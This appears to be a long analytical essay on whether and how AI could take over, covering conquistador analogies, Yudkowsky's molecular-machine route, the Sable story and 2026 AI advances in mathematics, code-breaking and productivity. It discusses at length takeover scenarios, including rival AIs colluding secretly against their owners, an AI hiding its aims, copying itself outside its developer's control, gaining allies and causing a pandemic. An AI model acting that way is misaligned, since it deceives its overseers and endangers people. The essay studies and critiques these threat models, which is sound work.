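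Karnofsky replies to those who rely on a balance of power that rival AI systems could side with one another against people. To do so, they would need to reach an agreement, keep it secret from their owners and trust each other to honour it. He says only that they would have many ways to communicate, such as email, which doesn't explain why they would keep their promises.

Nintil argues, more practically, that the odds in such a conflict aren't fixed. It finds plenty of danger even in an AI that can't use nanotechnology, self-improvement or superhuman persuasion, and is merely fast, has a perfect memory and plans well. But many of the moves such an AI could make depend on conditions that people can change, such as how easily a stranger can rent a large number of chips. Making society more resilient in this way might be easier than making sure that every AI has good aims.

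### Many skills at once

Another objection compares world conquest to a small bullseye that most possible AI systems would miss. An AI would have to excel at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organizations all at once, and a serious weakness in one could ruin the plan. The critics say that every person and every complex program has flaws, and that training removes only those that affect the job the AI is trained for. Bobby Fischer's belief in wild conspiracy theories, for example, did not harm his chess. Nobody trains an AI by having it conquer planets, so it could be hopeless at conquest even if it were brilliant at its work.

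The critics also expect specialists to beat generalists. The best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. If AI develops in the same way, the strongest systems will be collections of specialized programs under a fairly ordinary manager, which people could replace if it misbehaved.

Multiplying probabilities again makes the objection look stronger than it is, because skills are correlated, especially in AI. If eight skills were independent, only 1 person in 10^24 would be among the best 0.1% at all of them, and no such person would ever have lived. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas a person usually improves in only a few areas from one year to the next. Companies will also train AI in most of the skills on the list, because running a multinational corporation also requires planning, persuasion, security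 and research.

The objection is strongest against a single AI acting alone. A population of copies can divide the work, with some learning to break into computers while others study logistics, and they can use specialized programs just as people do. The critics' point about flaws is still serious, because the abilities of today's models, including OpenAI's research agents, are uneven, and a plan with many parts can fail at any of them. But one new model without the critical weakness would change this, and nobody will know which weakness is critical until someone tries such a plan.

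### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquerors have often lacked skills that their allies had. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, used three cases from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a small force can take over large parts of the world without godlike powers. He was answering people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than everybody else combined to take over.

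| Commander | Forces at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in 1519 | Took the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people, in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers, in 1532 | Seized the Inca emperor and ruled through him and later puppets; Spanish control was complete in 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about a thousand European soldiers | Captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 |

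The Europeans' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practice at invading unfamiliar societies and the people they met had no experience with invaders from overseas.

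In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you. A conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so roughly 99% of his army was local. An AI might gain power in the same way, by advising one human faction until the AI became the real ruler.

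Historians give those allies much more of the credit. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest "would have been impossible" without them. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and saw a chance to overturn the existing order. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. The historian Matthew Restall goes further and, according to HistoryNet, considers Cortés a mediocre captain who was lucky to survive a civil war among the native peoples and then wrote a history with himself as the hero.

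If the Tlaxcaltecs and others did most of the fighting for their own reasons, then the 500 men joined one side of an existing conflict and ended up in control, rather than defeating an empire by themselves. The lesson for AI is then less about how strong it must be than about how divided people are and whether a faction would accept its help. AI 2027 describes one such division, the rivalry between the United States and China.

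Disease also helped the Spaniards. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, the force Cortés brought back from the coast in 1520 included at least one person with smallpox. The epidemic struck the capital after the Spaniards fled and before they returned to besiege it, killing the new Aztec ruler. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

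Kokotajlo replies that the disease also killed Cortés's native allies, and that an epidemic that killed 90% of an empire's people would still leave a small force outnumbered a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. But an empire that loses its leaders and most of its people may lose far more than 90% of its strength, because too few people are left to give orders or collect food. Afonso is better evidence, since disease played no part in his success, though he wanted ports rather than empires, had excellent ships, and got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did.

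Three successes could also be a misleading sample. When someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He also said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same end. An AI that behaved like them would have a real chance of winning, but also a considerable chance of losing early and very publicly.

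In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed about half of his Spaniards. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, whose people could probably have killed them. The Tlaxcaltecs helped them instead, because they expected the Spaniards to behave like other powers they knew, which demanded tribute but left local government alone. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but Spain broke its treaties and took control of the whole region. People who can switch off an AI may likewise decide not to, because they need it against a rival and believe they understand its goals.

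## Molecular machines and the Sable story

Like Cortés, who depended on local allies, an AI in a data centre depends on people for its electricity, chips and factories. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could end this dependence very quickly by building its own molecular machines. He described how in 2008 and gave a shorter version in 2022. Nintil quotes the 2022 version as Yudkowsky's "lower bound", the simplest way he thinks such an AI could kill everyone.

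In this story, the AI designs proteins, orders them from companies that make them, and gets somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a primitive factory, which builds tougher machines. These run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, and spread around the world. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought an AI that could predict how proteins fold might be only about a week from advanced molecular machines.

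### From a protein to a factory

The route has five stages, and scientists have made much more progress on the early ones.

| Stage | By 2008 | By 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a protein's shape | Reliable mainly for proteins that resemble known ones | Accurate for most single proteins | Better predictions of how proteins fit together |
| Design a protein that does a job | New shapes and a few weak enzymes | Proteins that stick to a chosen target, often after screening thousands of candidates | General AI models design such proteins, and 11% to 27% of them work |
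| Build a first molecular factory | Shapes folded from DNA | A molecular arm that moves one molecule | Not tested in the 2026 protein experiments |
| Make it copy itself | Living cells only | Living cells only, some with laboratory-made DNA | Not tested in the 2026 protein experiments |
| Scale up | Vats of living cells | Vats of living cells | Not tested in the 2026 protein experiments |

Yudkowsky was right about the first stage, predicting how proteins fold. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could do this, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is not a superintelligence, did it for most single proteins in 2020. However, it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly fifty years, rather than working from physics alone.

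In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) explains why such measurements matter. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human bodies use DNA and ribosomes, because these are accidents of evolution that somebody has to observe. Nielsen expects an AI to get furthest by thought alone where people already have very accurate theories. Protein folding suited AI because the data already existed, but there is no comparable data on artificial molecular factories, since nobody has built one.

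Recent evidence on the second stage comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins, each meant to bind one of five target proteins. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound their target, with at least one success for each of the five. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though a different laboratory ran those tests.

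Anthropic had published a similar result in August. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that two outside companies made and measured 1,320 of Claude's designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound, with successes against 14 of 15 targets. Horsman (2026) objects in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude ran the specialist programs protein designers already use, with very long instructions on how to do it. Whether an AI understands proteins or is good at using other people's tools makes little difference to Yudkowsky's argument. The project's need for laboratory tests, which Horsman guesses cost over $100,000, matters more.

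With a success rate of 11% per design, an AI's chance of building a machine with many parts depends on how it tests them. Suppose the machine needs 20 new proteins, and each design works or fails independently. If the AI orders one design for each part, the chance that all 20 work is less than 1 in 10^19. If a laboratory tests 52 designs for each part, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one working design for every part. That takes 1,040 tests, fewer than in Anthropic's project. The low success rate therefore rules out a plan that relies on a single order, but not one that allows time to test many designs in a laboratory.

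The larger gap is between a protein that binds to something and one that works as part of a machine. A protein in a molecular factory would also have to let go at the right moment, move in the right order and respond to instructions. OpenAI's experiments tested only binding, so they are evidence about the second stage but don't show that an AI could design a working factory.

### The attempt to build with diamond

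Yudkowsky calls the final machines "diamondoid bacteria". titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, could find no scientific use of the phrase, but there was real research behind it, which aimed to build diamond-like structures by pushing atoms into place with a tiny tool. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the machine its members hoped to make. It might fit on a desk and would turn simple fuels such as natural gas or propane into products with every atom in its intended place. It would need electricity and cooling, so even this machine would be much less independent than Yudkowsky's.

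The researchers planned to place a few atoms on a diamond surface, then assemble complex structures, then do this in many places at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish everything but the factory by 2023. titotal found that they never managed to place the first atoms.

One difficulty is that a tool this small has to form a chemical bond with an atom to carry it, then break that bond to release it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away. In one simulation, a tool carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, where they bonded easily. But when the tool pulled back, tearing the carbon off again took less energy than leaving it there. A tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. In a later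 simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

Almost everyone in the project was a theorist. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few images of its surface, which were too blurry to show whether an atom had landed on it. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used such tools to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure".

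titotal guesses that factories of this kind are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Yudkowsky's own guess in 1999 had been 2010 at the latest. The review is good evidence that the problem is hard and that enthusiasts have underestimated it. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because the project was small and short of money, and one experimental team can't try many approaches.

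Kokotajlo made this objection in the comments. He asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years, and guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would build some very powerful molecular factory. He put the chance of their building one from diamond-like material at only about 5%, since many other materials might be good enough.

titotal replied that experiments would be the bottleneck. If the AI systems use people to run their laboratories, they have to work at a human pace. If they want automated laboratories, people have to build those first, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" could build such a laboratory in a year or two. But titotal asked why nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world, and why an AI that could control people so completely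 would need molecular machines.

Yudkowsky introduced molecular machines to explain how an AI with no material power could get some. In Kokotajlo's version, the AI needs a country's labour and laboratories before it can build them, so building them cannot be how an AI in a data centre first gains real power. The machines might still turn control of one country into control of the world.

### What living cells prove

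Defenders of the route often reply that living cells are already self-copying molecular machines. Some cells run on sunlight and build themselves largely out of air and water. This refutes the claim that self-copying machinery is physically impossible, and titotal agrees that bacteria are more promising than diamond because they have "the distinct advantage of actually existing".

But cells also show that self-copying achieves little by itself. If a single bacterium kept doubling every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria have had billions of years to do this and haven't, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. A new machine would face the same limits unless it were better than life in some important way.

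Yudkowsky expects diamond-based machinery to be better than protein because the bonds in diamond are much stronger than the forces that hold a folded protein together. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* argues that each of several such proposed advantages has a drawback. For example, a machine made largely of a rare material would have difficulty getting enough of it to copy itself. Even algae often stop growing for lack of iron.

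Cells have transformed the planet at least once. Nielsen describes how, about 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a way of using sunlight that released oxygen, which probably poisoned many other forms of life. So a new kind of self-replicator can cause a global catastrophe even if it isn't made of diamond. But these bacteria spread far more slowly than Yudkowsky's machines would, and existing life has since adapted to a world full of competitors. Living cells prove that the fourth stage is possible, but not that an AI could design something better than cells, or do it quickly.

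### Sable

Yudkowsky's second route has more steps and needs people for most of them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable becomes far more capable when a huge number of processors work together on one problem. During a long run on difficult mathematics, it recognizes that its aims differ from its makers' and starts planning to pursue its own.

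Galvanic then makes Sable available to customers. Sable gets a copy of itself running outside the company's control, acquires money and computers, and finds people to do what it can't. Unlike the seed AI of 2008, it doesn't begin by making itself smarter, because it can't be sure a smarter version would share its aims. Eventually it causes a pandemic. The survivors need its help to treat the sick and replace lost workers, so they give it more computing power and build robots for it to run. Only then does it become vastly more intelligent and develop molecular machines, after which it no longer needs people.

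This order of events removes one problem with the molecular route, because by the time Sable tries to build molecular machines, it has laboratories and robots and can do as many experiments as it likes. But by then it has also more or less won. The story therefore depends on the earlier steps, in which an AI with no body turns stolen computing time into influence over the world.

Several reviewers questioned the beginning of the story. Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog that the plot relies on a technical breakthrough that suddenly puts Sable far ahead of earlier models. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book's argument needs such a leap but hardly defends it, and the philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism. Without the leap, weaker versions of Sable would probably give developers some warning, and rival companies' models might detect what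 it is doing.

These reviewers are right that the story depends heavily on the leap, and the rapid progress of 2026 came through a series of models instead. A defender could reply that people might ignore the warnings from earlier models, but that is a different reason to expect disaster, because nobody in the story gets a warning.

The middle of the story is weak for a different reason: Sable has to keep succeeding for as long as the plan takes. Each thing it does is believable, since criminals steal money and recruit helpers all the time, but criminals also get caught. The reader can't tell whether Sable succeeds because it is clever or because the plot requires it.

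### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares expect real events to differ from the Sable story, and they argue that this doesn't weaken their conclusion. If you play against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, you will almost certainly lose, even though you can't predict its moves, because if you could, you would play as well as it does. In their view, a critic who demands to know exactly how an AI would defeat humanity is asking for the same kind of prediction.

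Nintil explains that Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the writer Vernor Vinge, and that it may be one reason people worried about AI have written so little about how a takeover would happen. Studying possible routes to a takeover has little point if an AI will always find one.

The prediction about chess is reliable because of what we know about chess. Programs and people have played an enormous number of games under the same rules, and ratings turn the results into odds. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

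expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800, very roughly the gap between the best chess programs and the human world champion, gives 99%. Nobody can calculate a rating for world conquest, because no AI has seriously attempted it.

Without such a record, raw ability is a poor guide. When the computer Deep Blue first played a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, it examined about 100 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider perhaps a few. Kasparov still won 4–2, so anybody who had used this difference to predict the winner would have been wrong. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, so the mistake would have been about the date rather than the eventual outcome, but the date matters a great deal for a fast takeoff.

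How much skill helps also depends on the game. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful child could do no better than draw. In a single game of backgammon, the best player in the world often loses to a decent one because of the dice. Taking over the world leaves much more room for skill than noughts and crosses, but luck and starting strength have each decided plenty of wars. Even the strongest chess program can lose if it starts with enough pieces missing, and an AI starts without an army or a factory.

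Yudkowsky thinks the real world favours the AI even more than chess does, because the world has rules that people haven't discovered. One example used to make this point is that people in the tenth century who tried to list every way of cooling a room would never have thought of an air conditioner, and might not have understood one if they saw it. Nintil replies that the example works only for a society that doesn't know the relevant physics, and that we roughly know the laws of physics.

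That reply is too confident. People can know a set of laws without knowing everything that follows from them. Nielsen gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly and was in some sense already implied by existing ideas about computation. Physicists also still can't use the basic equation of quantum mechanics to derive how water flows. So a superintelligence would probably surprise us. But the AI doesn't know the undiscovered rules at the start, and it may need experiments to find them, which would again require laboratories and time.

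The chess argument is little help in estimating how long an AI would need to gain power. Stockfish will beat you, but it can't checkmate you in three moves unless you play very badly. We know this without predicting any of its moves, because the rules limit what every player can do. Similarly, we can ask how quickly anyone could build a factory or run a set of experiments, even if we don't know the AI's plan. Many critics of fast takeoff want to discuss limits like these.

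The argument answers one common objection, that diamond machines won't work. Showing this would refute only one plan, and an AI that was better than humanity at the whole contest would choose another. But this assumes that the AI is better at the whole contest and can win from where it starts. Someone who doubts that an AI trained on code and mathematics will become a great strategist disputes the first assumption. The Stockfish analogy doesn't address that doubt, because being unbeatable at chess has not made Stockfish good at politics.

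### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

If you doubt that Stockfish would beat you, you can play it. Nobody can safely settle the argument about AI takeover this way, so people argue from scenarios. Nielsen, who believes the danger is real, thinks three paradoxes make it hard to argue well for either side.

The most convincing argument that AI could cause extinction would describe the path in detail, but such a description could help somebody follow it. When an AI investor complained that pessimists never explain convincingly how things will go wrong, Nielsen sympathized but thought this vagueness was something to "celebrate and preserve". The danger is a good reason not to publish instructions for making a weapon, but it doesn't excuse most of the gaps in takeover stories. Nobody becomes more dangerous by learning how long it takes to build a robot factory, or why two rival AI systems would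 trust each other.

Another is that a strong enough argument would make itself false, because people would act on it. If somebody around 1940 had shown convincingly that a nuclear bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build one, and the warning could later have looked like a false alarm.

The remaining paradox is that a path people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so it can't show what a superintelligence would add. But this applies only to a complete description. People can say that an AI designs a protein to do a certain job without being able to design the protein themselves, and most of the steps in Sable's story are like that. If a path does need only human abilities, the danger is greater, because it could arrive before superintelligence does.

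Anyone who does describe a scenario in detail faces a related problem, because readers can respond with a fix for that particular scenario. Leaving the scenario vague persuades only people who were already worried. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers a doomsday cult that asks an AI for a weapon. The usual objections are that developers will train the AI to refuse, that the weapon may not be possible, that hardly anybody wants to end the world, and that governments will control the necessary equipment. Nielsen answers each one and says the exchange could continue for many more rounds.

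Neither side should treat this as a victory. A fix protects nobody until someone puts it in place. For example, companies that make proteins to order could check every order, but the sceptic has to show that they will. Believers often respond to a fix by moving to another route. Another route may exist, but they should become a little less confident each time one fails, especially when they had chosen it as their clearest example.

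Nielsen suggests a way to discuss the danger without assuming a godlike AI. He first asks whether an all-knowing oracle could name a cheap and easy way to destroy the world. The answer depends only on physics and existing technology. If such a method may exist, the next question is whether an AI would find it. That is far from certain, because even a superintelligence might know only a tiny part of what the oracle knows. Nielsen suspects the answer to both questions is yes.

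Kokotajlo and titotal divided the problem of molecular machines in much the same way. Both thought there was about a 95% or greater chance that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is physically possible. They disagreed about whether a million superintelligences could build one within a few years. Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance but admitted that he had more or less made up the number, and said that as far as he could tell titotal was doing the same.

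## Superhuman mathematics and ordinary productivity in 2026

Kokotajlo and titotal could only guess what superintelligences would achieve in a laboratory, but 2026 provides a smaller test with real results. AI became better than people at some kinds of mathematics, including the kind used to protect computer systems. If such ability easily led to power, we should see signs of it in the economy, in computer security, or in how well companies kept control of their own models.

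### The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent programs had accepted it and two others had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

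Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI had solved another, about the flow of fluids, in September, but forecasters with excellent records still gave only a 10% chance that one more would be solved by the end of the year.

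Also in September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The agents translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof into Lean, so the mathematics was not new. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about how well AI can now put proofs into checkable form.

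*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 1,000 agents could repeat the first team's work in 28.7 hours. That is nine times as fast, but the second team had many more agents, and Anthropic gave it 47 results that the first team had already proved. The second team also wrote a third as much text and had no researcher directing it, which is more impressive than the speedup.

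### Breaking codes

Cryptography is the branch of mathematics that leads most directly to power, because it protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. It halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody had yet put HAWK into use. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

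RSA, an older and very widely used system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into two primes. The public record for factoring one of its challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 two people using AI coding agents raised it to 862 bits and then, 16 days later, to 896. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints the two factors that he found with Claude. The agents used a known method and adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, so this was more engineering than mathematics. Google DeepMind's agents later found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the 2048-bit keys that have mostly replaced them remain secure.

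### An ordinary year for the economy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on the Riemann hypothesis. He meant this as a warning about badly chosen goals, not an estimate of the problem's difficulty. Still, strikingly little of the world had to change before AI proved the hypothesis.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years. At this rate, output per hour would double in 33 years.

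AI has affected the economy so far mainly through what companies spend to build it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

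These figures are an incomplete test because they run only through the third quarter, which ended in September, before most of the year's famous mathematical results. Proving theorems also wouldn't be expected to make offices more efficient. But capable agents had been on sale for more than a year by then, and companies had strong reasons to use them. People have offered at least three explanations for the gap between AI capabilities and measured productivity.

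### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will arrive only as fast as people adopt it. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and reorganizing work around those products are separate jobs, and the last is usually the slowest. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings around them. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and the law often requires caution.

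Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, meaning what an AI can do, from power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. A model that proves the Riemann hypothesis is more capable, but it gains power only if somebody connects it to a bank account, a factory or a weapon, and people can refuse to do so. This directly challenges the fourth of the five steps, in which abilities become material power. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), summarizes the view as predicting that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

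The economic figures for 2026 fit this well, but there are replies. First, an AI company doesn't have to wait for others to adopt its models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so the first two steps can go ahead while other businesses are still deciding whether to use AI. Second, an electric motor could not redesign the factory, whereas an AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into a business. It can't authorize its own use, though, and in medicine or law getting permission may take longest.

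The third reply matters most for takeover. Slow adoption restrains those who ask permission first, but an AI that breaks into computers, or a government rushing to arm itself, may not wait for hospitals and insurers to decide. Ordinary productivity is therefore good evidence about how quickly AI will change most people's jobs, but much weaker evidence about what a hostile AI could do.

### Where checking is cheap

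Another explanation is that mathematics is unusual because anyone can check an answer easily. Suppose an AI's attempts at a problem succeed once in a thousand times. Then 5,000 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one correct answer. This search is practical if a computer can test each attempt, but an expert who needs a month for each would take more than 400 years. Easy checking also helps in training, because the developer can automatically reward the model for correct answers.

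The results of 2026 differ a good deal in how hard they were to check.

| Result | How people checked it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-896 | Multiply two 135-digit numbers | A fraction of a second |
| Riemann hypothesis | Run a proof checker | Just over 3 minutes for the fastest, 28 minutes for another |
| HAWK | Run the attack | Part of the 60 hours |
| Faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher | Two researchers studied the argument | Nearly a month |

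The times for the Riemann hypothesis come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival proof without AI. Williams reports that it is 900 pages long and that mathematicians are still working through it.

No program could verify the attack on AES. It works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires far more data than anyone could collect, so nobody can test it by running it. Mythos Preview found the attack in about a week. Anthropic's researchers, who are not experts in cryptography, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to confirm it and write it up. When a model can produce ideas quickly, the human work of checking them becomes the slow part, even in a subject as exact as cryptography.

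A proof can also be easy to check and nearly impossible to understand. Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into something readable, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet use the ideas behind the proof.

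If this reading is right, the third step is doubtful, because skill at mathematics and code won't carry over to work that has no quick test. Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Some evidence supports this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026) reports on a benchmark that measures whether the people who run software projects would accept an AI's code, which depends on taste and judgement as well as passing tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, up from 32.4% for its predecessor. On a measure of how many real remote-work jobs a model can finish alone, the starting score was 17.9%. Both scores are rising but remain far below the same models' performance in mathematics.

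The evidence on the other side comes from engineering and science. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch and substantial progress on robotics tests, and AI-designed proteins have worked in laboratories. But this work is fairly easy to test, since you can switch on a device to see whether it works, and a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds. These successes are limited evidence of how well AI could run a company or win over a government, where results may take years and people still disagree about them.

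Simple arithmetic also shows how AI can be superhuman at some work while productivity grows at an ordinary rate. If work that is easy to check takes up 5% of all working hours, an AI that doubled the speed of that work would raise output per hour across the economy by about 2.6%. An AI that did the work instantly would raise it by about 5%, which is only one percentage point a year if spread over five years.

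### Effects that come late and then fast

The last explanation is that AI's productivity gains are delayed. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, to about 3% a year. On this reading, companies are now buying chips, experimenting and reorganizing work, and the gains will come later.

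Genewein and colleagues give a reason to expect large effects even if the best models stop improving. They estimate conservatively that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a given AI task by three quarters each year. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work on the scale of the HAWK attack, which cost $100,000 in July 2026, would cost about $6,000 two years later. Genewein and colleagues call the result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with the machines that made physical work cheap.

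However, they also cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Productivity growth hasn't visibly responded, so cheaper AI can't be enough on its own. The stronger argument for a sudden effect is that a company has to reorganize only once. After it has built its work around AI agents, it can replace each model with a better one in a day, and may gain quickly from several years of progress it had been unable to use.

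Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof implies a more alarming kind of delay. Williams quotes him comparing the proof to a private company announcing that it has "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Uranium at 15% can't make a practical bomb, but most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. If AI ability develops similarly, we should expect little visible effect until very late. The comparison depends on the assumption that intelligence lies on a single scale, with mathematics near the dangerous end. People who stress that mathematics is easy to check deny this.

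Forecasts of sudden acceleration have failed before. Fisher and Severini give the example of Henry Adams, an American historian who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining. In 1909 Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

None of the three readings comes with a forecast for particular years, but each implies something about them.

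| Reading | 2027 | 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption sets the pace | Productivity grows at 1% to 3%, whatever new models can do | Much the same, with gains spreading slowly from one industry to the next | Growth well above 3%, or rapid change in heavily regulated work |
| AI excels where checking is cheap | More famous proofs and faster software, with little change in most offices | A wide gap between work with automatic tests and work without them | Large gains in management, teaching or negotiation |
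| Effects come late and then fast | Little change overall, but large gains at a few reorganized companies | Growth clearly above its recent range, and still rising | Flat productivity at companies that reorganized years ago |

The national productivity figures for 2027 will barely help distinguish the three readings, because all of them allow for an ordinary year. Even the 2028 figures may not settle the question. If productivity grew at 3% instead of 2.1% for two years, output per hour would end up 1.8% higher, and economists could easily disagree about the cause. Comparing different kinds of work, and companies that have reorganized with those that haven't, should give an answer sooner.

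The third reading is also hard to refute, since someone can always say that the delay is longer than expected. If the delay is forty years, as it was with electricity, the third reading becomes the first. Only the version in which the effects arrive within a few years matters for fast takeoff, and nothing in the economic record of 2026 yet favours it over the others. The mathematical record should make us less confident in ruling it out, because expert forecasts of AI's ability were badly wrong in the same year.

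### Software security

Ability should turn into power soonest in software security, because breaking into a computer requires no factory or permission. The technology site Clubic reported that organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

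The percentage of flaws that were exploited held steady, but the number exploited more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. The steady percentage also suggests that AI isn't just finding trivial flaws, since the share worth attacking would then have fallen.

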